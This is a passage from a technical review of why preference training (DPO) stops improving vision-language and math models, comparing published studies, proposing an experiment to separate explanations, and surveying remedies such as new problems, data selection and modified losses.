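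They also varied which model wrote the chosen answers. Before any reinforcement learning of the final model, its average score was 47.27 when the answers came from a copy of the same model that had been improved by reinforcement learning. With answers from larger Qwen models, the average was 44.90 (72 billion parameters) or 42.89 (32 billion). The untrained model scored 43.31. The related generator worked best here, as with text models. But the improved copy itself averaged 47.87, so the trained model may simply have caught up with a better version of itself. Part of the gain over the untrained model could also come from tidier answers that are easier to score, because the original model had followed the required format on only 42% of the training questions.

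The combined loss also addresses a known failure of DPO. With DPO alone, the chosen answers became less likely during training, though the likelihood of the rejected answers fell faster. Adding the SFT loss made the chosen answers more likely but reduced the margin between chosen and rejected answers, and the best model in this experiment was not the one with the largest margin.

### The studies side by side

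| Study | Base model | SFT before DPO | Source of the preference pairs | Sizes | Measure | Result as data grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 665,000 examples, including the three preference datasets | The same datasets, with dataset answers or the model's own as chosen | 2,500 to 10,000 | Nine benchmarks | Small average gain from 5,000 to 10,000; reportedly weaker beyond 15,000 to 20,000 |
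| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | 43,408 captions from GPT-4o | The SFT model's captions of mostly new images, ranked by a critic | Up to 218,000, then 139,000 more | Captions without invented details | Plateau, then 3.4 points after the refresh |
| Fu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | The same 665,000 examples | Captions from other models against LLaVA's provoked errors | Up to 22,000 | CHAIR and AMBER | Still improving |
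| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | No added stage | The model's answers from text against its answers from page images | 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 | VTCBench | 43.29, 50.27 and 53.77 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No added stage | Answers from a copy improved by reinforcement learning against badly formatted ones | 9,155 | Familiar and new answer formats | DPO's lead over SFT grew during the run |

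The studies share no common size at which preference data stops helping. One team reports weaker gains at 15,000 to 20,000 examples, while another model was still improving at 100,000. The amount of overlap with the SFT data also does not clearly predict when gains weaken. The earliest weakening occurred in the study that reused the most SFT data, but the captioner stopped improving for a stretch even though nearly all of its images were new to it.

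Each model's distance from its target seems at least as important. Qwen3-VL-8B started 20 points below its own performance on text, and each pair included an example of the better behaviour. LLaVA-1.5, trained again on its own SFT data, could learn only from its old answers or from new ones it generated itself. Yet it still had many errors to correct, as the results with targeted pairs showed. A plateau can therefore mean that a particular way of making pairs no longer produces useful contrasts, even though the model is still far from its limit.

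Some of the differences may come from which parameters were trained rather than from the data. Liang and colleagues trained all of Qwen3-VL-8B. In a test with 30,000 pairs and shorter documents, this scored 57.18, compared with 51.21 for training only the language model and 47.21 for training only the image encoder on the same data. Zhang and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters at every stage, so their captioner may have levelled off partly because those parameters could not represent much more.

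## Is the shared source the cause of the multimodal plateau?

Zhu and colleagues suspected that reused SFT data had weakened the gains in LLaVA-1.5, and the Tencent team blamed a fixed reference model for its captioner's plateau, but neither group tested its explanation in isolation. If overlap is the cause, a model should level off when its preference pairs share images or a generator with its supervised data, while a model trained on equally good pairs without that overlap should keep improving. No published study seems to have made that comparison, so the shared source has to be weighed against other explanations, some of which have more direct experimental support.

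### Does the model use the image?

DPO's loss does not require the policy to use the image. If rejected captions mention people more often than chosen ones, the policy can widen the margin on most pairs by mentioning people less, whatever the photograph shows. Further pairs then reinforce a wording pattern the policy has already learned, even when the photographs are new. If this causes the plateau, DPO should work about as well with the images removed.

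Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, used DPO to train Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs whose questions came from the LLaVA conversations. The model's MMHal score was about the same or slightly better when they removed every image from the pairs.

Their method, mDPO, adds a second comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. Let $v_w$ be the original image, $v_l$ a random crop that has lost much of its content, and $q$ the question. The added loss is

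$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid v_w,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v_l,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid v_l,q)}\right)$$

Only a change that depends on the image can lower this loss. Suppose the policy has learned a habit of wording that makes a caption three times as likely as under the reference model, whatever the photograph. Both fractions equal 3, their logarithms cancel, and the loss stays at $\ln 2$. mDPO also keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds an anchor, a term that grows when the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

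| Training of Bunny on the 10,000 pairs | MMHal score (0 to 6) | Answers with invented details (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56 |
| DPO with the anchor | 2.36 | 53 |
| DPO with the image comparison | 2.50 | 48 |
| DPO with both (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42 |

Wang and colleagues then varied the number of pairs. Scores rose with more data under mDPO but stayed flat under standard DPO. Both methods used the same pairs and settings, so they also made the same number of updates at each dataset size. Familiar questions, a familiar generator or too many updates would have affected both methods, so the data alone can't explain why only standard DPO failed to improve. The images still contained useful information that training with the standard loss didn't extract.

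One could object that the crops are new data, since each pair gave mDPO a comparison that DPO never had. The shared source might have left the model nothing to learn from the contrast between the answers, without affecting what it could learn from the contrast between the images. The scale experiment also covers only one small model and one benchmark. About half of mDPO's lead over DPO at 10,000 pairs comes from one of MMHal's eight question types, questions with a false premise about the image, on which mDPO scored 4.17 and DPO scored 1.50. Training with mDPO also made Bunny's descriptions less complete, reducing their coverage of the objects in AMBER's images from 75.6% to 67.4%.

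The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are more relevant to overlap, because the model's SFT data include the LLaVA conversations. Training on these familiar questions with DPO lowered the model's MMHal score from 2.19 to 2.14, while training with mDPO raised it to 2.39.

DPO does not always neglect the image, though. Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, built vision-language models from public components and trained them on 3.2 million SFT examples. They then continued with either DPO on 20,000 pairs or SFT on the chosen answers from those pairs. To compare the results, they detached each model's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into vectors, and trained a simple classifier on its output. Classifiers trained on the DPO encoders were nearly two percentage points more accurate than those trained on the SFT encoders on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled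 photographs. Accuracy improved with more preference data but not with more SFT data, which is hard to explain if DPO was learning from the text alone. Song and colleagues trained every parameter, whereas Wang and colleagues trained a small added set and used different pairs. Either difference might determine whether a model relies on the text instead of the image.

### Do easy pairs crowd out hard ones?

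A preference pair can also stop being useful because it is too easy. If the rejected caption adds an elephant to a kitchen scene, the policy soon learns to avoid it, and a thousand similar pairs add little. If this explains the plateau, gains from easy pairs should level off as early with new photographs as with familiar ones, and hard pairs should keep helping with either.

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, measured the difficulty of preference pairs in two ways. The first was the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The second was the difference between the log-probabilities that LLaVA-1.5 gave the two answers. A large difference in favour of the chosen answer marks an easy pair. They used 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers came from weakening the image or inserting errors into good answers.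 They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 90% of the pairs, sorted the other 10% into four equal groups by difficulty, and tracked the policy's implicit reward on each group. The reward stayed lower on the harder groups throughout training, and three random seeds gave almost the same curves.

Qiu and colleagues call this overfitting to easy pairs. But the policy had never trained on the pairs in the four groups, so doing well on the easy ones is a form of generalisation, though an uneven one. The evidence of harm comes from two other benchmarks, SEED-Bench and GQA, which test general understanding of images.

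| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER descriptions with invented details (%) | SEED-Bench | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 36.4 | 66.1 | 62.0 |
| DPO | 35.7 | 57.8 | 45.3 |
| DA-DPO | 28.0 | 64.8 | 59.8 |

DA-DPO, their remedy, multiplies the base $\beta$ of 0.2 by a number between 1 for the hardest pairs and 2 for the easiest, giving values from 0.2 to 0.4. This restrains easy pairs only after the policy has learned to separate them, because a larger $\beta$ increases a pair's influence on the policy but also makes its weight, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, shrink faster as the margin $m$ grows. At the first step, the easiest pairs have twice the influence of the hardest. The two are equally influential at a margin of about 4.4, and at a margin of 10 an easy pair has less than a third of a hard pair's influence.

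It also raises the average $\beta$ to about 0.3, which by itself could keep the policy closer to the reference model and preserve its general abilities. The DPO row in the table doesn't control for this, since it comes from a model the dataset's creators had published. The ranking of pairs may matter too. When Qiu and colleagues replaced CLIP with a larger model of the same kind, the SEED-Bench score fell from 64.8 to 56.2, although the average $\beta$ should hardly have changed. The drop could also reflect large variation between single runs.

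If the easy pairs are the problem, deleting them should help. Removing the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs raised the GQA score from 45.3 to between 53 and 56, but lowered the SEED-Bench score from about 58 to between 50 and 52. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deletion also discards useful variety.

They also trained a separate model on each quarter of the data, which keeps the number of pairs equal. With CLIP as the measure of difficulty, the share of answers mentioning absent objects rose from 41.3% for the hardest quarter to 52.7% for the easiest, as the explanation predicts. With LLaVA-1.5's log-probabilities, the four results were 46.7%, 42.3%, 48.3% and 46.3%, in no clear order. (Qiu and colleagues suspect that the hardest quarter contains wrong labels.)

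SFT on a generator's answers makes similar answers more probable, so pairs with familiar chosen answers should count as easy by the log-probability measure. In the second set of results, that measure did little to predict which pairs were useful. These results come from one dataset, with one run per quarter, but they don't support the idea that a shared source harms training by making pairs easy.

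"Easy" can also mean that the policy already gives the rejected answer a very low probability, which strengthens squeezing. *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, the conference version of Zhang, Cai and colleagues' study of squeezing, modifies the DPO loss by multiplying the rejected answer's part by a weight that shrinks towards zero as that answer becomes less likely. On 10,000 simple captioning examples, standard DPO often put more than 80% of the probability on a single token, compared with 50% to 60% under the modified loss. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25 under standard DPO but stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 under the modified loss.

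In a further test, Zhang and colleagues let the most improbable rejected answers back into training. CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, dropped from 142.6 to 137.4. Skipping the preference stage gave 140.7, so for captions, preference training with these pairs was worse than no preference training. On two broader benchmarks, it was still slightly better than skipping the stage. Very easy pairs can evidently hurt performance, but they did not vary the size of the dataset or its overlap with SFT, so they did not test whether such pairs produce a plateau.

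### Does the loss suit the output?

In models that produce both images and text, DPO may work better for one than the other. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, ran DPO on the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, which represents an image as 576 tokens, each from a fixed list of 16,384. For image generation, they used 288 pairs with a real photograph as the chosen answer and a generated image as the rejected one. After 1,000 updates, the larger model's loss was 0.691, almost exactly $\ln 2$, and its images matched their prompts no better than before. Pairs of two generated images gave the same result. For questions about images, training on 1,300 text pairs lowered the loss to 0.219 and improved the answers.

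Rao and Rachuri attribute the plateau to the discrete image tokens. They argue that the quality of a picture depends on all 576 tokens together, while DPO's loss adds up contributions from individual tokens. If each preference pair carries almost no signal, a larger dataset would not help either.

The loss is weak evidence that the shared source caused the plateau, because every DPO run starts at a loss of $\ln 2$. With Rao and Rachuri's $\beta$ of 0.1, a loss of 0.691 corresponds to a margin of about 0.04, compared with 14 for a loss of 0.219. The policy had hardly moved, but the loss doesn't identify the cause. Rao and Rachuri found that gradients from image pairs were about 14 times larger than those from text pairs, so small gradients don't explain the plateau, but the image gradients were less aligned with one another. The average cosine similarity between gradients from successive pairs,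 which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.006 for images and 0.040 for text. More pairs usually help when noise obscures a weak common direction, and the image experiments used only 150 to 288. Rao and Rachuri acknowledge that larger datasets remain untested.

Discrete image tokens don't prevent DPO from working, since an earlier study obtained large gains from it on the same model family. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, had Janus-Pro generate four images for each of 5,600 prompts and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. The average score on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether images match detailed prompts, rose from 38.56 to between 53.90 and 57.81, depending on the reward model.

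The improvement was mostly limited to prompts like those in training, which came from T2I-CompBench's own collection. On GenEval, which uses short, templated prompts, the score went from 78.04 to between 77.31 and 80.03. Still, Tong and colleagues found that adding more prompts of the training kind improved results on both benchmarks, even though Janus-Pro had generated both images in every pair. Repeating the procedure for several rounds eventually lowered the GenEval score.

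Neither study offers much evidence about the plateaus in LLaVA-1.5 and Tencent's captioner, because those models generate text, and Janus-Pro's own text pairs gave DPO a clear signal.

### Does the kind of data favour one method?

Preference datasets differ in the answers they contain, and one made for DPO may make DPO look better than it is. This worried Song and colleagues, whose 20,000 examples came from a collection designed for preference training, so they built two subsets closer to ordinary SFT data and repeated the comparison. The scores are averages over 16 benchmarks, for models with language components of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

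| Chosen answers in the data | SFT, 1.5B | DPO, 1.5B | SFT, 3B | DPO, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 59.1 | 61.0 | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| Under 60 words, no marked reasoning | 59.5 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| Under 30 words | 59.3 | 60.1 | 62.5 | 63.0 |

DPO stayed ahead in every case, but its lead shrank by more than half between the first row and the last, mostly because its scores fell by 0.9 points while SFT's rose by 0.2. Song and colleagues suggest that short answers leave less difference between chosen and rejected answers. Zhu and colleagues' experiments fit this, since pairing the dataset's answers with the model's own helped least on book covers, where the answers were a word or a phrase.

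The opposite change showed that SFT, unlike DPO, depended heavily on the new data resembling the earlier SFT data. When 80% of the examples had long answers or special reasoning tags, unlike most of the earlier data, SFT's average fell from 62.2 to 53.2, while DPO's held steady.

The kind of data therefore affects how much a model gains from DPO, but a separate experiment by Song and colleagues suggests another reason the gains stop. They increased only the amount of preference data.

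| Preference examples | Average over 16 benchmarks | Reading text and charts |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 61.0 | 62.6 |
| 40,000 | 61.2 | 62.6 |
| 60,000 | 61.4 | 64.0 |
| 80,000 | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| 100,000 | 59.8 | 60.8 |
| 150,000 | 54.7 | 50.1 |

The average barely changes between 20,000 and 80,000 examples, then drops by more than six points. Redundant data could explain the flat stretch but not the drop. The largest run also had 7.5 times as many updates as the smallest, at the same learning rate. SFT got worse on the largest datasets too, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to preference pairs. Song and colleagues think a learning rate suited to longer training might reduce the damage.

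### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A direct test would try every combination of familiar and new photographs with familiar and new captioning models. Researchers could take 160,000 photographs from one collection, split them randomly into two halves, and choose two captioning models of similar quality, X and Y. They would train one policy by SFT on X's captions of the first half and another on Y's captions of the same half. X and Y would then write new captions for both halves. A judge would compare captions only with others by the same model, so that stylistic differences between X and Y could not predict the label.

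Each policy can now train on four kinds of preference data, which combine familiar or new photographs with a familiar or new generator. Generator X is familiar to one policy and new to the other, and generator Y is the reverse, so any difference in quality between the two generators cancels out.

The datasets could contain 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 pairs. Every run would use 2,500 updates of 32 pairs, so only the variety of the data would differ. The model would see the smallest set 16 times and the largest set once. The test photographs should come from a collection that neither stage used, and a different judge should score the captions. A few more runs would test the rival explanations.

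| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Shared photographs | New photographs keep helping after familiar ones stop, with either generator |
| Shared generator | A new generator keeps helping after the familiar one stops, with either set of photographs |
| Neglect of the image | All four curves level off together; removing the images changes little; mDPO's image comparison lifts all four |
| Easy pairs | Hard pairs from familiar sources beat easy pairs from new ones; the four curves coincide once the pairs match in difficulty |
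| Fixed reference model | Updating the reference model restarts progress on all four kinds of data, with no new captions |
| Too many updates | Scores do not fall as the dataset grows; doubling the updates on the same pairs makes them fall |
| Loss unsuited to the output | The loss stays near $\ln 2$ throughout, while another training method improves on the same pairs |
| Kind of data | Short captions level off earlier than long ones, whatever the overlap |

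Several of these explanations could be true at once. A gap between results on familiar and new data that widens as the dataset grows would point to the shared source, since a constant gap would not explain a plateau.

Measuring that widening takes many runs because it is a difference between two differences. With three random seeds, the main experiment needs 72 runs, and each average for familiar or new photographs at a given size covers 12 of them. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the estimated widening has a standard error of about 0.3. An effect of 0.6 points would then be just detectable, which is as much as DPO gained in total between 3,000 and 20,000 examples in the study by Song and colleagues.

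## What makes additional preference data useful again?

Most developers will try a remedy and see whether the scores improve, rather than pay for 72 training runs to find out why their preference data stopped helping. They can collect new problems or new answers, train on fewer but more instructive pairs, change the loss, or stop training sooner. Each remedy addresses a different failure, so the one that helps suggests the cause.

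### New problems

As a model improves, a fixed set of problems yields fewer usable pairs. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem with probability $p$ and makes ten attempts. A pair needs one correct attempt and one wrong one, and the chance of getting both is

$$1 - p^{10} - (1-p)^{10}$$

The chance is 99.8% when $p$ is 50%, 65% when $p$ is 90%, and 10% when $p$ is 99%. A problem that the model solves only 1% of the time is just as unproductive.

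In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran several rounds of DPO on two models, with new problems for one and a fixed set for the other. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mathstral-7B by SFT on 500,000 mathematics problems with solutions from GPT-4o. The first round of DPO reused these problems. The policy wrote several solutions to each, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer matched GPT-4o's. Their version of DPO also compares unfinished solutions by how often the model goes on to finish them correctly. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 53.8% to 55.0% for Llama and from 61.4% to 66.7% for Mathstral. This round added the policy's own mistakes to problems and answers that SFT had already used.

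In later rounds, the most common answer among the policy's own solutions replaced GPT-4o's answer. Each round's reference model was a copy of the previous round's final model. Llama trained on about 160,000 new problems each round, while Mathstral trained on the same 300,000 every time.

| Round | Llama-3.1-8B, new problems (MATH, %) | Mathstral-7B, fixed problems (MATH, %) |
|---|---|---|
| After GPT-4o's labels | 55.0 | 66.7 |
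| 1 | 55.9 | 67.8 |
| 2 | 56.6 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 57.0 | 68.2 |
| 4 | 57.4 | – |
| 5 | 57.8 | – |

This fits the idea that a fixed set of preference data eventually stops helping, but it is not a clean test. The two models differ, and Mathstral started almost 12 points higher. The evidence for its plateau is a single drop of 0.4 points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.7 on MATH's 5,000 test problems. Jiao and colleagues also changed $\beta$ and some other settings between Llama's rounds.

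Jiao and colleagues treated the models differently because Mathstral's developers had already trained it on the collection that supplied Llama's new problems, and Mathstral did not improve when the researchers tried those problems for preference training. Familiarity alone doesn't seem to explain this, since Mathstral had just gained five points from the 500,000 problems in its SFT data. The labels may explain the difference between the two results. GPT-4o can correct a mistake that the policy makes most of the time, whereas a majority vote among the policy's own answers marks that mistake as correct.

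New problems therefore help when the old ones have become too easy or remain too hard, if the labels are good enough. They need no human-written answers, but Llama's five rounds used up almost 800,000 problems, with 16 sampled solutions for each. Jiao and colleagues could not do the same for programming, where good problems are scarce.

### New answers to old prompts

When new prompts are hard to find, a developer can collect new answers to existing prompts instead. This helps when the existing pairs are out of date because the policy no longer makes the mistakes in them. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, compared several ways of collecting new answers with LLaVA 1.6-7B.

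The experiments started with POVID, a public dataset of 17,000 pairs. Its chosen answers come from LLaVA's own SFT data, and GPT-4V made the rejected answers by inserting errors into copies of them. Ordinary DPO trained on these fixed pairs. Online DPO kept only the prompts, while the current policy wrote both answers during training and the larger LLaVA 1.6-34B judged them. Mixed DPO used either a fixed pair or a new one, with equal probability.

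Amirloo and colleagues also devised bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS), which makes pairs without an outside model. It hides about 99% of the image from the policy, gives the policy the first part of each sentence in an SFT answer, and has it complete the sentence. The completions tend to contain plausible guesses about things hidden from the policy. The SFT answer becomes the chosen response, and the version with guesses becomes the rejected one. If a separate text-comparison model scores the two as nearly the same in meaning, the policy generates new completions.

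| Training of LLaVA 1.6-7B | POPE | MMHal, judged with the image | LLaVABench | MM-Vet | Objects covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| DPO, 17,000 POVID pairs | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 40.6 | 73.5 |
| Online DPO, POVID prompts | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 43.3 | 68.5 |
| Mixed DPO | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 42.8 | 74.5 |
| DPO, 5,000 POVID pairs | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 71.8 |
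| DPO, 5,000 BDHS pairs | 88.8 | 2.71 | 86.3 | 43.4 | 75.6 |

POPE tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in an image, LLaVABench tests open-ended answers, and MM-Vet tests knowledge and visual reasoning. Fixed pairs did more to reduce invented objects, as their makers intended, but they lowered the scores on open-ended answers. New samples did better on open-ended answers but were less effective at reducing invented objects. Mixed DPO kept most of both benefits.

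The 5,000 BDHS pairs beat the full POVID set on five of the study's eight benchmarks. Some of that advantage comes from using fewer pairs, since a random sample of 5,000 POVID pairs matched BDHS on MM-Vet and closed about two-fifths of the gap on LLaVABench. BDHS did worse than either POVID set on MMHal, where it scored slightly below the untrained model. Having the policy write new rejected answers during training raised the MMHal score to 2.99 but lowered the LLaVABench score to 85.0.

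The usefulness of new samples depends on the judge that ranks them. When LLaVA 1.6-7B judged its own answers in online DPO, its MMHal score was 2.72, no better than before training, and its MM-Vet score fell to 40.7. The method therefore needs a stronger judge and enough computing time to generate answers throughout training. The Tencent team's captioner also improved after its developers refreshed the captions and the reference model, which required captioning another 200,000 images.

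The Apple study also compares familiar prompts, taken from the SFT data, with a varied set of new ones. With 5,000 pairs of each and GPT-4 inserting the errors, LLaVABench scores were almost identical (86.6 for SFT prompts and 86.7 for new ones). The new prompts did better on MMHal (3.33 against 2.96), but the SFT prompts did better on POPE (87.6 against 85.6) and MM-Vet (41.5 against 38.0). New prompts therefore had no general advantage, at least at this size. Small differences in any of these results deserve caution, because Amirloo and colleagues searched over learning rates, values of $\beta$ and numbers of passes, and reported the best run for each method.

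### Fewer pairs, chosen with care

A dataset can also contain enough good pairs, but mixed in with many redundant ones. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested whether a model needs to train on every pair. For each of 16,500 mathematics problems, they paired a solution from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 3-billion-parameter model of the same family. A judge model rated every solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as whether it used the facts of the problem correctly. They then trained Nemotron-8B on only the pairs whose ratings differed most on one of these qualities.

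Training on the 5,000 highest-contrast pairs brought accuracy on hard mathematics problems within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with the full set. Even 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.3 points over the starting model. The most reliable criterion was step coherence, which measures whether each step of a solution follows from the one before.

This result has two possible explanations. Sorting by contrast may have helped by removing pairs in which the larger model's solution was no better, a known weakness of labeling pairs by which model wrote each solution. Or the gains from adding pairs may have leveled off before the full set, in which case a random 5,000 pairs would have done about as well. Training on such a subset would distinguish between these explanations.

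The correctness of the final answers was a weak guide to which pairs were useful. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues had one model write both solutions in each pair and tried every combination of correct and incorrect answers for the chosen and rejected solutions. Nemotron-8B started at about 71.1% on mathematics and finished between 71.9% and 73.0% in all four cases, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. Developers who keep only pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer may therefore be discarding useful data.

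Selection reduces training time but not the compute needed for judging. Averaging five ratings for each of 33,000 solutions takes at least 165,000 outputs from the judge, which in this study had 120 billion parameters. Selection therefore makes sense mainly for a developer who plans many training runs on the same data.

*Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that letting the policy choose its own data, by keeping whatever it learns from fastest, works badly without other criteria. Despite its name, Data-DPO selects SFT examples, not preference pairs. It gives the policy one temporary update and measures how far the loss on each example falls. It then trains a small scoring model, with a loss borrowed from DPO, to predict which examples the policy responds to most.

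The full method adds this score to a quality rating from another model and a measure of how different an example is from those already selected. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on a tenth of Vision-Flan, a set of 186,000 visual instructions, as a percentage of the model's performance when trained on all the data.

| How the examples were selected | Relative performance (%) |
|---|---|
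| Model preference alone | 92.33 |
| Model preference and quality | 93.25 |
| At random | 95.30 |
| Model preference and diversity | 99.26 |
| Quality and diversity | 100.21 |
| All three | 102.63 |

Random subsets of 5%, 10% and 15% scored 92.96, 95.30 and 93.82, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Adding diversity had a much larger effect, raising the score by 6.9 points when added to model preference and by 9.4 when added to preference and quality. Sun and colleagues suggest that the examples a model learns fastest all come from one narrow, easy region of the data.

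The same could happen with preference pairs. Choosing pairs only for the contrast between their answers might fill a dataset with one kind of obvious mistake, as may have happened when Xiao and colleagues used the worst of 400 answers as the rejected one. Also requiring the selected pairs to differ from one another would guard against this, but neither Lee and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested that combination on preference data.

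Selection scores also go out of date. When Sun and colleagues measured preferences on a copy of the model that had already trained on 5% of the data, the final result dropped from 102.63 to 97.76. Selection took about 19 hours on one GPU for a dataset of 99,000 examples, so repeating it is practical.

### Changing the loss

DPO keeps widening margins that are already wide enough, even with better data. To stop this, a developer can change the loss, most simply by adding the SFT loss on the chosen answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) call this regularised preference optimisation in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*.

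Liu and colleagues give the example of a dataset with one comparison, in which A beat B, and no data on a third, worse answer, C. DPO's loss alone does not stop probability from moving to C. The added term, $-\log\pi_\theta(A)$, does stop it, because the term is lowest when A has all the probability. Raising $\beta$ would not help because, as Liu and colleagues point out, $\beta$ changes the size of each pair's update but not its direction.

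The extra SFT term also helps when answers share parameters. In the dog example, the probability of the correct caption peaks at 63%, when DPO has lowered the captioner's one parameter by about 0.55. Beyond that point, the SFT term opposes further decreases in the parameter.

If SFT has already taught the policy the chosen answers, the added loss has nothing to teach at first, but it still works as an anchor. In the two-caption example, its push on $s$ is

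$$q_w - p$$

where $q_w$ is the share of accurate captions among the chosen ones and $p$ is the policy's own rate. With both at 90% the push is zero. If DPO takes the policy to 97%, the SFT term pulls it back with a strength of 0.07. That is welcome if the policy is overshooting a habit such as bold text, but the same term resists a policy that is becoming more accurate than its teacher.

Liu and colleagues prove that their method can match any policy whose answers the data cover well. The proof assumes that the data also cover the answers the SFT term imitates, and the chosen answers are the natural ones to use for that term. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) object that the guarantee needs a convexity condition that language models don't meet, and they show that it can fail without that condition. The SFT term may still help in practice,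 as it did for Chen and colleagues' vision-language model, but its benefit is less certain than the theorem suggests.

Huang and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is DPO's penalty for leaving the reference model, which is too weak for answers that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose a policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in 1,000 times. The KL divergence is then the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9. For an answer ten times rarer, it rises only to 9.2, although the data contain a tenth as much evidence about that answer. The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, so the penalty becomes about ten times larger.

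Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, changes one line of DPO. With $z$ for the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's, DPO uses $\log z$ for each answer and the new loss uses

$$z + \log z$$

If only the chosen answer's probability rises, DPO has to make that answer about ten trillion times more likely to reach a margin of 30. The new loss reaches that margin when the answer is about 28 times more likely, and the pair then loses most of its weight. But the added term fades for answers that become less likely, so the loss can still be low when the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely.

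The guarantee for this method assumes that the reference model generated both answers in every pair. The captioning company would meet that condition by sampling captions from its SFT model. Pairs from other models violate it, but the mismatch should be smaller if the same generator also produced the SFT data, because SFT has already brought the reference model closer to that generator.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* describes a simulation in which the best of three answers made up 93% of the answers in the data, but the reference model almost never gave it. Chi-squared preference optimisation treated the best answer as uncertain and chose a worse one.

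The same paper introduces PEPO, which makes no assumption about where the answers came from. PEPO splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a policy on each, using a small set of added parameters and a slightly more cautious version of DPO. To answer a prompt, it gives each answer the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, after a correction for scale, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose one policy divides its probability equally between captions A and C, while another gives A 90% and D 10%. Without the correction, the lowest values are 50% for A and zero for C and D, so PEPO always writes A. If training moves probability to an unjudged answer in one policy, PEPO removes it unless the same answer also gains probability in all the others.

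Training on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many other models, gave these win rates against the starting model. Each figure is from that method's best pass.

| Starting model | PEPO | Chi-squared | DPO with SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

PEPO is slower to use because it runs several policies for every answer, and it does not produce a single model that a developer could train further. Each policy also sees only part of the data, and for the Mistral-based models, quality dropped when PEPO used more than two policies.

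PEPO is unlikely to remove a generator's quirks. If one model wrote all the chosen answers with bold text, every part of the data would contain the same clue. The policies would then all favor more bold text, and PEPO would reward that agreement.

### Choosing how much data to use

Stopping sooner is the easiest remedy for overoptimisation, but it requires a signal that tracks answer quality, and the loss on held-out preference pairs tracks it poorly. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, stopping DPO where that loss was lowest gave a worse checkpoint than the one with the best win rate. Checkpoints with a higher loss often produced better answers. One likely reason is that confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. A wrongly ranked pair has a loss of 0.97 when $\beta m$ is −0.5 but 3.05 when it is −3, so a few confidently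 misranked pairs can raise the average loss while most answers are still improving.

Accuracy on held-out pairs has a different weakness when the pairs share a source with the training data. Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models from LLaVA 1.5-7B on three datasets and tested each on held-out pairs from all three.

| Trained on | Accuracy on POVID (%) | Accuracy on RLHF-V (%) | Accuracy on VLFeedback (%) |
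|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 99 | 24 | 56 |
| RLHF-V | 12 | 86 | 52 |
| VLFeedback | 61 | 54 | 81 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the POVID and RLHF-V models each did much worse than chance on the other's dataset. In POVID, the rejected answer is an edited copy of the chosen one, whereas in RLHF-V the chosen answer is the edited copy, because people corrected a model's answer. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned to recognise editing. A developer who tested the POVID model only on POVID's held-out pairs would have seen near-perfect results even though the model had learned the wrong thing.

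The test should therefore use prompts from a collection that neither SFT nor the preference data drew on, and it should score the policy's own answers. If a model scores them, it should not be the judge that labelled the pairs. The developer can train on, say, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 pairs, trying more than one learning rate at each size, and keep the smallest set whose score is within the margin of error of the best. The highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck, so a fair estimate for the chosen model needs a second set of test prompts, unused until the end.

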